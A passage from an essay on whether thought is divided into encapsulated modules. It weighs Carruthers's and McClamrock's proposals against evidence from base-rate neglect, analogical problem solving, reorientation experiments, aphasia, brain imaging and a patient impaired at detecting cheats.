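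Broadcasting explains isotropy in fair detail but explains less about Quinean properties, because no specialised process has access to the whole belief system. One process might keep a running score of the belief system's simplicity and adjust it after each change of belief, as a program can do with a Bayesian network. But it would have to receive every change that affected the score, and the workspace broadcasts only a little information at a time.

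### Combining conclusions in words

A message can reach the right domain without being combined with information from other domains. In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers gives an example of how language might combine them. Suppose one module's output becomes the sentence "the toy is in the corner with the long wall on the left", and another's becomes "the toy is by the blue wall". Both sentences mention the toy and a wall, so the language system can insert "blue" into the first to produce "the toy is in the corner with the long blue wall on the left".

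The person then hears the new sentence in inner speech. Her comprehension system processes it as it would another person's speech and makes it available to all her conceptual modules. The conclusions each module produces from it can go into further sentences.

Stephens objects that this doesn't explain what directs the language system. It could combine "he bought brand X" with "the good people are boycotting brand X", or just as easily with "brand X comes in a red tin". Shared words limit the possible combinations but don't determine which is worth making. He also doubts that repeating a sentence internally would get it to the right module without a sorter. Carruthers can answer this second objection if every module receives the sentence and responds only to what it can use, but he then needs something like Barrett and Kurzban's locks and keys.

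Carruthers also considers how we decide whether to believe a new sentence. He starts with testimony, since people had to judge what others told them before they could judge theories of their own. Even children under four reject statements such as "cats bark", although they will reason with them in a game of pretend. If a person's memory is organised by content, she can check "buffaloes are dangerous" by looking for a conflict among her beliefs about buffaloes and her beliefs about harmless things, without going through all her beliefs.

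This check takes little processing, but it can miss indirect conflicts. Suppose she believes that Peter's pet is a buffalo, that Peter's pet lives at the farm school, and that every animal at the farm school is harmless. A search for buffaloes finds the first belief, and a search for harmless things finds the third. Neither finds the second, which connects them. In Carruthers's account, the modules can draw conclusions that prompt further searches, so she might eventually find the second belief. But each search takes time, and she needs some rule for when to stop.

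To account for simplicity, Carruthers turns to the theory of relevance that Sperber developed with Deirdre Wilson. On this theory, a listener tries the most accessible interpretation of a remark first and accepts it if it yields enough information for the effort involved. Carruthers suggests that people could apply a similar rule to their own inner speech and believe the sentence that is simplest and most informative. Sperber likewise claims that relevance would favour simplicity and conservatism, though he admits his proposal is still vague.

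This is the most direct attempt of the four to explain Quinean properties, but a sentence that takes little effort to process may greatly complicate a person's other beliefs. "The moon landings were faked" is easy to understand, yet to accept it, most people would have to give up beliefs about thousands of engineers, the rocks the astronauts brought back, and the governments that tracked the flights. A search by content might find a few of these conflicts and so give a rough estimate of conservatism, without measuring it across the whole system. That may be enough if people judge conservatism only roughly.

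Carruthers keeps a weaker form of encapsulation than Fodor's. In this paper, he says that a module could accept any proposition as input if it consulted only a limited range of beliefs while processing it. His later requirement of wide-scope encapsulation is weaker still, because a module could meet it with access to all but one of the beliefs held elsewhere. Such a module might be specialised, but psychologists could not study it without a theory of nearly everything else the person believed.

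Carruthers required wide-scope encapsulation because he thought a process with access to everything would take too long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Samuels's reply that a process may have access to a whole store of information and still use very little of it, just as a person with access to a whole library may consult only a few books. Brooke-Wilson argues that encapsulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping computation within practical limits. For example, a program that worked out perfect chess moves from the rules alone would be completely encapsulated but too slow to be practical.

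A good method of selection would help an undivided mind as much as one with separate domains. So if psychologists discovered such a method, they would have answered the main objection to McClamrock's proposal but not yet shown that the proposal was true.

### A cheap rule with predictable failures

People often miss relevant information, so it would be unreasonable to demand a method that always finds it. A local rule that takes little computation and usually selects what matters could solve the selection problem. The rule must use only a little information, or applying it would amount to the survey it was meant to replace. Its failures should also be predictable. Otherwise, a theorist could explain any result afterwards by saying that a message had or had not been passed on.

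A rule can operate without anything choosing it each time, so the regress does not start again. Evolution or habit may have put the rule in place. For example, a person blinks when a finger comes near the eye, and nothing has to decide that a blink is the right response.

Stephens argues that people revise their beliefs with modules and rules of thumb that approximate Fodor's holistic ideal. He expects such a system to leave some inconsistencies that the person cannot remove, and finds support in research on distorted memories and delusions. But a single process that searched carelessly would also leave inconsistencies. To support a particular rule, researchers would need to find the errors that rule predicts.

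Barrett and Kurzban describe an experiment in which Paul Rozin and colleagues offered people fudge in the shape of faeces. The participants were more reluctant to eat it than the same fudge in another shape, although they knew it was fudge. We would expect this mistake from a mechanism that responds to how food looks and cannot use the person's knowledge of what it is made of. However, the experiment concerns disgust, and a rule for passing messages between conceptual domains would need separate evidence.

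Such a rule might let one domain send another a standing request for information, without either examining the other's contents. When the woman hears about the boycott, the people domain sends the shopping domain a request for information about anyone buying brand X. The shopping domain adds this request to a short list, which it checks whenever it records a purchase.

Under this rule, the order of events should matter. If the woman hears about the boycott and later sees her companion buy the coffee, she should draw the conclusion about him. If she sees him buy it first, she should often miss the connection, because the request was not yet on the list when the shopping domain recorded the purchase. A process that surveyed all her beliefs would make the connection in either case. An experimenter could give people the two facts in different orders, some days apart, and then ask what they thought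 of the companion. Those who missed the connection would also have to show that they remembered both facts, to rule out forgetting.

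## Experiments on reasoning: relevant knowledge left unused

Psychologists have long studied people who know all the facts needed for a conclusion but don't draw it. McClamrock cites one such experiment, about a taxi, as evidence that belief formation "in practice is grossly local". If thought consists of separate domains, we should expect such failures, because a fact stored in one domain will often not reach another.

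But people also leave facts unused for other reasons. They may not notice that a fact matters, fail to recall it at the right moment, or think it isn't worth the effort of taking into account. A person with no encapsulated subsystems could do any of these things. To tell these explanations apart from encapsulation, we need to know what happens when an experimenter rewords the problem or gives a hint.

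### The cab problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, describe a hit-and-run accident involving a cab at night in a city with two cab companies. Of the city's cabs, 85 per cent are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness says the cab was blue. The court tests him under similar conditions and finds that he names the correct colour 80 per cent of the time, whether the cab is green or blue. The problem is to estimate the probability that the cab in the accident was blue.

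The usual answer is 80 per cent, the same as the witness's reliability. To see why this is too high, imagine 100 accidents in which the colours of the cabs match the proportions in the city:

| | Witness says "blue" | Witness says "green" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cab | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Green cab | 17 | 68 | 85 |
| Total | 29 | 71 | 100 |

The witness says "blue" 29 times, but the cab is blue in only 12 of these cases, or about 41 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

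*(0.80 × 0.15) / (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41*.

So the cab was probably green, even though the witness is fairly reliable. The proportion of cabs of each colour is the base rate, and psychologists call the tendency to give it too little weight base-rate neglect.

Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, gave problems like this one to about 1,500 people, most of them applicants sitting the Hebrew University's entrance exams. In the cab problem, 36 per cent answered 80 per cent, and only about one in ten came close to the correct answer of 41 per cent. Experts make the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard estimated the chance that a person who tests positive for a disease has it, when the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test wrongly gives a positive result to 5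 per cent of healthy people. The correct answer is about 2 per cent. Almost half the participants said 95 per cent, and only 11 gave the right answer.

The base rate is part of the question, so poor memory can't explain these results. People can also use the base rate, since almost everyone answered 15 per cent when Tversky and Kahneman left out the witness. Nor are people generally unable to combine two uncertain sources. Bar-Hillel gave 27 people a version with two witnesses, one who said the cab belonged to the smaller company and was right 80 per cent of the time, and one who said the opposite and was right 70 per cent of the time. About half the participants took both witnesses into account but still ignored the base rate, answering 55 per cent, midway between the 80 per cent implied by the first witness and the 30 per cent implied by the second.

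Bar-Hillel concluded that people ignore base rates because they think they should ignore them. On her account, people rank information by how relevant it seems and combine only pieces that seem about equally relevant. In an earlier study by Don Lyon and Paul Slovic, participants read arguments for relying on the base rate, on the witness or on both. Half chose to rely on the witness alone, although the arguments they had read included the correct one.

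This account predicts that people will use a base rate if it seems more relevant. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing one sentence of the problem. In the new version, the two companies are about the same size, but green cabs are involved in 85 per cent of the accidents. The correct answer is still 41 per cent, but the median answer fell from 80 to 60 per cent. The accident figures, unlike the number of green cabs in the city, suggest that green cab drivers are reckless, which gives people a reason to think that a green cab caused this accident.

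Icek Ajzen found a similar difference when he asked people how likely a student was to have passed an exam. Their estimates were 34 percentage points higher when they were told that 75 per cent of the class had passed than when they were told that 75 per cent had failed. The difference was only 12 points when they were told that a researcher had deliberately picked a sample with those proportions, since such a sample gives no evidence of how hard the exam was. Sloman (2003), in *Causal Models can be Used to Predict Base-Rate Neglect*, predicted people's answers to the cab problem by assuming that they consider only what they regard as causally relevant.

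But the effect of causal wording is uneven. Bar-Hillel used five causally worded problems with the same numbers, and the median answers ranged from 38 to 75 per cent. In one of them, a pump has two motors, one of which has a long history of breakdowns, and the median was 40 per cent, almost exactly right.

Kopp (2025), in *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context*, found no benefit from causal wording. His data come from 48 people he tested in 1988. Each solved cab problems and urn problems that required the same arithmetic. In the urn problems, most of the urns were green and the evidence was the colour of a ball drawn from one of them. The correct answer averaged 38 per cent, as did the participants' answers to the urn problems, but their answers to the standard cab problem averaged 60 per cent.

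Only 29 per cent of the individual answers to the urn problem were close to the correct one. Another 35 per cent were close to the base rate alone, and 25 per cent were close to the figure for the evidence alone. These errors partly cancelled out in the average, which made people seem to reason well about urns and badly about cabs. When the evidence was three balls instead of one, the correct answer rose to 88 per cent, but the average answer hardly changed. People had neglected the evidence, much as they neglected the base rate in the cab problem. A fixed barrier around either kind of information would not explain why people neglected different information in different stories.

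McClamrock could reply that the domains involved depend on the story. Perhaps accident figures reach a domain for people's behaviour, which then sends a message about reckless drivers to whatever process assesses the witness, while figures about the number of cabs go somewhere else. This is possible, but Bar-Hillel's account explains the same results without assuming any domains.

Some recent research also suggests that people sometimes fail to use base rates they have access to. *Errorless Irrationality* (2026) reports on 125 people who had learned about a common disease and a rare one from examples. In experiments of this type, one symptom goes with both diseases, and each disease also has a symptom of its own. Given only the shared symptom, the participants preferred the common disease 68 per cent of the time, in line with its higher base rate. Given the two distinctive symptoms together,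 the same people went against the base rate and preferred the rare disease 67 per cent of the time.

Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, notes that psychologists dispute how general base-rate neglect is, and argues that it may involve two separate mistakes, one for each of two base rates. In the cab problem, these are how often cabs are blue (15 per cent) and how often the witness says "blue" (29 per cent). The right answer is the witness's reliability multiplied by the first figure and divided by the second. Someone who does neither gets 80 per cent. Shavit has not yet tested whether people make the two mistakes independently. Even if they do, his method would measure how much weight they give each base rate, but not what stops them from giving it more.

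### Does the intuition have access to the base rate?

A better defence of encapsulation is that 80 per cent may still feel right to someone who has worked through the cab problem, just as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. The wording of a problem might affect only slow, deliberate reasoning, while a faster process that produces the feeling remains encapsulated. To rule this out, we would need evidence about the fast process.

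Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for such evidence in *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*. Participants might learn that a group contained 995 IT engineers and 5 boxers and that one member was strong, and then estimate how likely he was to be a boxer. They were told to use the statistics for some problems, and for others to ignore the statistics and use what they knew about such people. If quick judgements based on stereotypes had no access to base rates, a conflicting base rate should have made no difference on the second kind of problem.

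Zhu and colleagues scored the estimates out of 100 by how well they followed the instruction. Across both instructions, the average score was 83 when the stereotype and the base rate agreed, and 61 when they conflicted. Conflict also slowed people down, from about 6.1 to 7.6 seconds, and made them less confident. These effects were not reliably smaller when the instruction was to ignore the base rate. A second experiment, with less extreme groups of about 700 and 300, also found lower scores for conflicting problems.

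So people seem to take in the base rate even if they disregard it in their answers. This counts against the idea that a stereotype-based judgement is encapsulated from statistics, but six seconds is long enough for some deliberate reasoning. The base rate also appeared on screen after the description, which may have made it harder to ignore. If the effect is nevertheless intuitive, it resembles the way a word's meaning interferes when people try to name the colour of the ink it is printed in.

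Zhu and colleagues also describe an older view that their results challenge. It holds that people judge by stereotype to save working memory (the limited capacity for holding information in mind), because using base rates takes more of it. This would explain why people neglect base rates without assuming encapsulation. Saving memory this way might often be sensible, since a quick judgement is good enough if little depends on it. But the view doesn't fully explain the cab problem, in which accident figures are no easier to use than the numbers of cabs.

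### The general and the tumour

The cab problem supplies all the relevant facts at once. In everyday thinking, a person has to find them among everything she knows, and they may concern a very different subject. Gick and Holyoak studied this in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), using a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. How can a doctor destroy the tumour without harming the patient?

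One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that only the tumour receives a strong dose. Before trying the puzzle, some participants read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off. He divides his army into small groups and sends each along a different road, so that they all arrive at the same time.

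Pedone (2001) summarises the results of these and later experiments by Gick and Holyoak:

| Condition | Approximate share who found the solution |
|---|---|
| No story | 10 per cent |
| Story, but no hint | 30 per cent |
| Story, after a hint to use it | 80 per cent |

The hint did not contain the solution. Participants only had to think of the story to use it, but most did not until someone suggested it. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), people use analogies without prompting much less often when the two problems come from different domains and look dissimilar.

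We would expect this result if military and medical knowledge belonged to separate subsystems, but we would also expect it from an ordinary memory search guided by similarity. A problem about a tumour reminds people of hospitals, and it doesn't mention armies or roads. In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) predicted that people notice analogies through cues of this kind, and that a general idea drawn from examples would make a solution easier to transfer.

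*Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning* describes a result that gives some support to *schema induction*. People were more likely to solve the tumour problem without a hint if they had read two stories with the same solution, one about the general and one about a fire chief. Two stories that differed on the surface helped more than two similar ones, apparently because readers could work out what the stories had in common. Neither story was about medicine, so it is hard to see how adding the second could have helped if a fixed barrier separated medicine from everything else. It could have given people a more general description of the solution, which a medical problem could bring to mind.

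The effect of the hint also distinguishes this failure from a visual illusion, since no hint makes the Müller-Lyer lines look equal. But the effect does not rule out McClamrock's domains, because he allows messages to pass between them. After the hint, a domain containing the story might send another a short message such as "divide the force and bring it together at the target". Gick and Holyoak's earlier paper describes a very similar principle as a summary that a reader might draw from the story.

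Alternatively, people may compare the story and the problem in detail, matching the fortress with the tumour, the army with the rays, and the small groups with weak rays. The match would be imperfect. For example, the mines threaten the army itself, whereas strong rays threaten the tissue around the tumour. The story also mentions many roads, but the solver has to supply the many paths by which rays could reach the tumour, because they aren't mentioned in the problem. This process needs many facts from both subjects at the same time, so a short message would not be enough.

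Hashemi and Tubau (2025), in *The effect of spatial structures on analogical problem solving*, provide some evidence about which of these happens. They gave 128 students the fortress story, either with or without the sentences that place the fortress in the middle of the territory and describe roads spreading out from it. About 92 per cent of the students in each group understood the story's problem and solution. Before the hint, only 5 per cent of one group and 6 per cent of the other solved the tumour problem. After it, the total rose to 36 per cent for those who had read about the layout and 20 per cent for those who had not.

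Both versions contain the principle of dividing the force and bringing it together, so the difference suggests that the students used more of the story than the principle alone. But the layout might instead have helped them grasp the principle. In a second study, students drew the story instead of summarising it, so they had to supply a layout even if the story didn't. The totals were 50 and 42 per cent, and the gap between the versions was no longer significant.

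The hint helped far fewer people than in the earlier experiments, and most of the students in the first study failed even after receiving it. People must therefore see how to apply the right memory as well as find it, and a failure to apply it can again be explained without a barrier. In a third study, students who had invented their own problem with the same structure were more likely to solve the tumour problem without a hint, so what they had done with the story affected whether they could find it later.

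### Finding a corner again

Research on how animals and children regain their bearings is stronger evidence for encapsulation. In 1986 the psychologist Ken Cheng reported experiments in which rats found food in a rectangular box. He took them out, disoriented them, and put them back in an identical box with the food buried in the same place. The box's shape narrows the search to two corners. If the food was in a corner with a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right, the diagonally opposite corner has the same arrangement.

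The walls and corners also differed in brightness, pattern and smell, enough to tell the two corners apart. Yet the rats often dug in the wrong corner, in some experiments about as often as in the right one. They could perceive and remember the differences, since they learned to use them when trained repeatedly on a fixed location. Cheng suggested that rats regain their bearings with a geometric module that uses only the shape of the surrounding space.

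In 1994, Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke ran a similar test on children aged 18 to 24 months. Each child watched an adult hide a toy in a corner of a small rectangular room, and was then turned around with her eyes covered until she was disoriented. In an all-white room, the children searched the correct corner and the opposite one about equally often. They did the same when one wall was bright blue, although adults used the blue wall to identify the correct corner.

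In 1999 Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson asked adults to repeat recorded speech continuously while they watched an object being hidden and then searched for it. Much like the toddlers, these adults largely failed to use the blue wall, but adults who clapped along to a rhythm still used it. The researchers concluded that adults need language to combine the colour of a wall with the shape of a room, as in Carruthers's sentence about the long blue wall.

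If this is right, the geometric module meets Fodor's definition better than anything in the cab or tumour experiments, because the blue wall is in plain sight and directly relevant, and a process with access to that information would probably use it. Later experiments, however, make it less likely that the module is strictly cut off from such information.

In 2002 Amy Learmonth, Lynn Nadel and Nora Newcombe compared a room like Hermer and Spelke's with one four times as large. Young children ignored the coloured wall in the small room but used it in the large one. Room size does not change how much language a child has, and a module that could not receive information about colour should ignore the wall in both rooms. A more likely explanation is that distant landmarks are better guides to direction, and children may give the coloured wall more weight when it is more useful. A few steps across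 a field can completely change the direction of a nearby bush but will barely change that of a distant church tower.

Kristin Ratliff and Newcombe re-examined the experiment with adults in 2008. They obtained the original result when people did not know in advance that they would have to find something, but not when people received explicit instructions. A spatial task interfered with the use of colour at least as much as repeating speech did, and in a larger room neither task prevented people from using colour. Repeating speech therefore seems to make people less likely to notice or remember the wall, but not unable to use it. Fish, which have no language, can also use a coloured wall together with the shape of a tank.

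Supporters of the module have replied that children may use a coloured wall without using it to work out which way they are facing. A child might remember that the toy was near the blue wall and walk towards that wall. Sang Ah Lee, Anna Shusterman and Spelke reported some evidence for this in 2006. Disoriented children could find a toy hidden in a distinctive container, but did not use that container to choose between two identical ones elsewhere. On this view, the module for regaining one's bearings is still encapsulated, and a separate process uses the landmark.

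The reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because success with a landmark can always be attributed to a second process. The rats' errors can also be explained without a geometric module. An animal might store a view of its surroundings from the place where it found the food, and later move about until what it sees matches that view as closely as possible. In a rectangular box, the edges of the walls look much the same from diagonally opposite corners, so the animal would sometimes settle in the wrong one. By 2008 Cheng himself doubted that a module of the original kind was needed.

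### Access that varies with the task

The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have proposed a way to describe people who seem both to know and not to know something. They argue that to predict what someone will do, we need to specify what information is available to her for each purpose, as well as what information she has. For example, many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt" but agree at once that "dreamt" does, because the information is available to them for checking a word but not for finding one.

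Elga and Rayo represent such a person with an access table, which lists tasks or circumstances and the information available in each. For a typical participant in the tumour experiment, part of the table might look like this:

| Task | What she can use from the story |
|---|---|
| Retell the story | The general divided his army and the groups met at the fortress |
| Solve the tumour problem | Nothing |
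| Solve the tumour problem after a hint | The general divided his army and the groups met at the fortress |

Saying simply that she knows the general's strategy would be misleading, because we would then expect her to solve the problem. Denying that she knows it would be just as misleading, because she can repeat the strategy. The table predicts what she will do in each case but doesn't explain why the second row is empty. The cause could be an encapsulated domain, a poor retrieval cue or a lack of effort.

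The American philosopher David Lewis had earlier described his own beliefs about the town of Princeton in a similar way. He believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but he used different ones on different occasions and so did not notice the inconsistency. Once he noticed it, he concluded that both ran roughly from north-east to south-west.

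Lewis's beliefs were fragmented, but nothing prevented him from comparing them. An encapsulated process would also produce an uneven access table, with information available for some tasks and not for others, but those gaps would remain whatever the person noticed and however hard she tried. In these experiments, a hint, a change of wording or a larger room removes many of the gaps, at least for some people.

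McClamrock's domains could have gaps of either kind. If what one domain sends another depends on the task, a hint might change the messages without changing either domain's access to the other's contents. But then it would be much harder to find the boundaries by studying what people overlook. A participant who fails to think of the fortress may have a medical domain that never received the message, or a single store of memories in which nothing about tumours led her to the story. In either case, she would fail before the hint and could succeed after it.

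## Brain damage and brain imaging

A healthy person who overlooks a relevant fact may need only a hint to use it. Brain damage, by contrast, can permanently remove one ability while leaving others intact, and brain imaging can show which areas become active during a task. Both have given researchers good evidence that the mind has specialised parts, including some for thinking, but it is less clear whether those parts also have restricted access to information.

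### What a double dissociation shows

Suppose a stroke leaves a patient unable to recognise faces but still able to read. This is a single dissociation. One mechanism might still handle both tasks, with faces putting more strain on it. But if another patient can recognise faces and can no longer read, the two cases form a double dissociation. Difficulty alone can't explain this, because faces would have to be harder than words for one patient and easier for the other.

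*Modularity and the Possibility of a Cognitive Neuroscience of Central Systems* (Goel and Grafman, 1993) describes the search for dissociations as a search for modules. It also points out that "module" has more than one meaning. Modules in a computational procedure depend on restrictions on the flow of information, while modules in a physical mechanism depend on how strongly its components act on one another. A brain could have both kinds of module, but evidence for one kind is not automatically evidence for the other.

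A firm might have two accountants, one who prepares tax returns and one who pays wages, both of whom can open every file. If the first falls ill, the tax returns stop but the wages continue, and if the second falls ill, the reverse happens. The firm shows a double dissociation, although neither accountant is encapsulated. Conversely, two encapsulated subroutines may run on the same processor, so that a single fault stops both.

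Double dissociations can also occur between surprisingly similar abilities. *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour* reports on 19 patients with a disease that destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes. Five did markedly worse on questions about the long-term consequences of social behaviour than on questions about the short-term ones, and one showed the opposite pattern. Few people would conclude that the mind has separate modules for short-term and long-term social consequences, since the two tasks may have nearly everything in common except one step each. A double dissociation shows that each ability depends on something the other doesn't need, but it doesn't show how much the two abilities share.

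### Arithmetic without grammar

Some of the best-known dissociations involve aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with severe aphasia and extensive damage to the left hemisphere. One of them, S.O., had been a university professor with advanced training in mathematics. The men could not reliably tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man" when matching sentences to pictures, but they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59:

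| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences (out of 100, chance 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written sentences (out of 100, chance 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Addition (out of 20) | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Multiplication (out of 20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Division (out of 20) | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Subtraction in both orders (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Sums with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

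The sums with brackets are the closest parallel to grammar, because anyone who works through 36 ÷ (3 × 2) from left to right will get it wrong. The three men made quite a few mistakes on these sums, but the first man ignored the brackets in only four of his answers, the second in one and the third in two.

Varley and colleagues suggest that language and arithmetic may have separate mechanisms for handling structure, or that they may share one mechanism, which the damage cut off from language but not from arithmetic. On the second interpretation, the men lost a connection rather than a specialised component. We still wouldn't know how much information that connection normally carried, or what other information the shared mechanism could use.

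*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews many cases in which people with severe aphasia solved logical and causal problems, found their way around, or worked out what others believed. One patient understood that a person who had not looked inside a familiar container would expect its usual contents, even though it held something else. *Recursive Subsystems in Aphasia and Alzheimer's Disease* reports that people with Broca's aphasia, who have great difficulty producing sentences, could answer questions about what characters in pictures were thinking, though only in short, simple phrases.

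The opposite pattern also occurs. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome may have intellectual disabilities but nearly typical language, and some people with brain injuries reason poorly but keep their full command of language.

Carruthers suggests that language combines the conclusions of separate domains. Fedorenko and colleagues count the aphasia cases against this suggestion, and add that deaf people who grew up with little access to language can still learn mathematics and reason about chains of causes. If these people can bring together information from different subjects, something other than language must combine it. But a patient could pass most tests of arithmetic or logic without combining distant subjects. A better test would require her to connect, say, a fact about coffee with a fact about politics without using words.

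Fedorenko and colleagues call the evidence from aphasia "unequivocal", but *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* objects that the patients in the best-known case studies have mainly lost grammar. They can still match single words to pictures, and may therefore have some inner speech. Varley's three patients did each match at least 60 of 66 spoken words to the right picture. *Impaired reasoning* also finds that patients with a more basic loss of language, who do very badly on such tests, reason poorly.

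These patients may reason poorly because they lack language, or because the damage has spread to neighbouring areas that support reasoning. Recent work on logopenic aphasia, a progressive disease that affects word-finding, shows how hard it can be to tell which explanation is right. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* describes a comparison of 14 people with the disease and 28 healthy people. Calculation was the patients' worst numerical skill, and they did worse with numbers overall than the healthy group even after the researchers controlled for language scores. So language and arithmetic can decline together without arithmetic depending on language. *Beyond language* notes that the pattern fits damage to parietal areas that process numbers.

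### What the language network ignores

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. To find a person's language areas, researchers compare the brain's response to sentences with its response to something similar but meaningless, such as lists of invented words. The areas they find, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, make up the language network.

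Fedorenko and colleagues report that the language network responds strongly to speech, writing and sign language but is largely "silent" during arithmetic, logic, computer programming tasks and reasoning about other people's thoughts. Its borders can be sharp. *Situating the left-lateralized language network* mapped it in individual people and found that adjacent networks responded very little to meaningful sentences, or even became less active. Averaging several brains can hide such borders, because the same network lies in a slightly different place in each person.

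Other neuroscientists think this picture is too tidy. Forkel and Hagoort (2024), in *Redefining language networks*, argue that language depends on constant interaction between widespread areas, including some below the cortex. In 2024 and 2025, Fedorenko and colleagues published replies to three critiques, one of which claimed that language is distributed throughout the brain. Imaging can also miss divisions that damage reveals. *Remapping and Reconnecting the Language Network after Stroke* points out that nearly every language task activates the same areas, although damage to different areas causes very different problems.

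Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025), in *What does it mean to understand language?*, try to reconcile the two sides. They propose that the language network builds only a shallow representation of a sentence, based on how people use words. Deeper understanding requires it to send information to other networks, which build models of minds, objects and places. Those networks also respond to pictures and events, so they are not part of the language network even though they are active during language.

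If a network responds mainly to language, this is evidence that it is domain-specific. Casto and colleagues also describe the language areas responding as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to an ordinary sentence about walking a dog. Readers know that ideas have no colour, but the network does not seem to use this knowledge, which suggests that it is encapsulated in this respect, like vision in the Müller-Lyer illusion.

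The comparison is imperfect because the strength of a response measures only total activity. Two sentences could produce the same total in different patterns, and knowledge about the world might affect the pattern. The language network also responds weakly to pictures and silent films, which may mean that some information reaches it from elsewhere, or that people silently put what they see into words. In any case, Fodor already thought that the analysis of language was encapsulated, so to challenge his view of central processes we need evidence about the networks that receive the language network's output.

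### Networks for minds and objects

In 2003 Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher reported that an area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet responds selectively when people think about what others believe. Their participants read stories in which a character had a false belief, and stories in which a photograph no longer matched the scene it showed. Both kinds of story require the reader to keep track of an outdated representation, but the area responded much more to the stories about beliefs. This area is part of what neuroscientists call the theory of mind network.

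In 2016, Jason Fischer and colleagues looked for a similar specialisation for intuitive physics. They showed people unstable towers of coloured blocks and asked either which way a tower would fall or whether it contained more blue or yellow blocks. Certain parietal and frontal areas were more active when people predicted the fall than when they compared the colours, although the towers were the same. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) treats social and physical reasoning as relying on distinct networks in the human brain, and finds a matching division in language models.

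These studies support specialisation for thinking as well as for perception, which Fodor would not have predicted. He expected specialised neural structures to go with restrictions on information flow, so by his own reasoning the studies are slight evidence that central processes are restricted too. The evidence is only slight because a network can be specialised for one task and still need information on any subject. The theory of mind network, for example, may be used only to work out what people think and want, but to work out why a neighbour has sold her shares, we may need to consider what she has heard about a bank, a drought or her brother's health.

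Activity in a brain area also doesn't show that the ability depends on it. Imaging studies often find that the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is active when people think about other minds. Yet *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* reports that patients with damage there could still reason about an opponent's reasoning in a competitive task. Only three people in the comparison group with other lesions had damage near Saxe and Kanwisher's area, too few to show whether that area is more important than the medial prefrontal cortex.

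### The man who missed cheats

If Cosmides and Tooby's proposed module for detecting cheats exists, brain damage might prevent someone from detecting cheats without affecting similar kinds of reasoning. *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange* (Stone, Cosmides and colleagues, 2002) describes such a patient, R.M. A bicycle accident at the age of 25 damaged his orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, and the front of both temporal lobes, and cut off the main input to the amygdala on each side.

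They tested him with the Wason selection task. For example, a car's owner might have the rule "If you borrow my car, you have to fill up the tank". Each of four cards describes one person. One side shows whether the person borrowed the car, and the other shows whether he filled the tank. The visible sides read "borrowed the car", "did not borrow the car", "filled the tank" and "did not fill the tank". To find out whether anyone has cheated, we need to turn over the first and last cards. Most people get this right, but only 5 to 30 per cent solve a puzzle of the same form about an ordinary factual statement.

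People also do well with rules about safety, such as "If you do a trapeze act, you must use a safety net". Stone and colleagues could therefore compare 18 problems about social exchange with 23 about precautions, matched for length and difficulty. They also tested R.B. and B.G., two patients whose damage partly overlapped with R.M.'s:

| Correct answers | R.M. | R.B. | B.G. | People without brain damage |
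|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions | 70.0% | 85.0% | 100% | 71.0% |
| Social exchange | 38.9% | 83.0% | 100% | 69.8% |

R.M. was as good as most people at noticing when someone had skipped a safety precaution, but much worse at noticing when someone had cheated. His two scores differed by 31 percentage points, compared with an average of about one point for people without brain damage. Difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because the problems he got wrong were not the ones other people found hardest. The amount of damage doesn't explain it either, because R.B. had lost more brain tissue and did not show the same gap. R.M.'s family says he also fails to notice in daily life when someone is taking advantage of him.

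Stone and colleagues acknowledge that this is a single dissociation, and that a patient with the opposite pattern would greatly strengthen their case. Careful matching also can't rule out that R.M.'s general mechanism for checking rules works but no longer receives usable information about people's intentions. To recognise cheating, we may need to work out what each person wants and intends, and R.M. had trouble recognising words for mental states and noticing when a character in a story had said something awkward. In *Theory of mind broad and narrow*, Ermer, Guerin and colleagues found that reasoning about social exchange activates areas involved in theory of mind, while reasoning about precautions does not.

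An experimenter could test this by telling R.M. explicitly who wanted what and who owed what to whom. If this raised his social exchange scores to the level of his precaution scores, the fault would probably lie in the input to his reasoning. If it made no difference, a specialised mechanism for social exchange would be more likely. Either result would be evidence about specialisation, not encapsulation. To show that such a mechanism was encapsulated, we would need evidence that, in people in whom it still worked, it ignored something relevant they knew.

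### Losing animals but keeping tools

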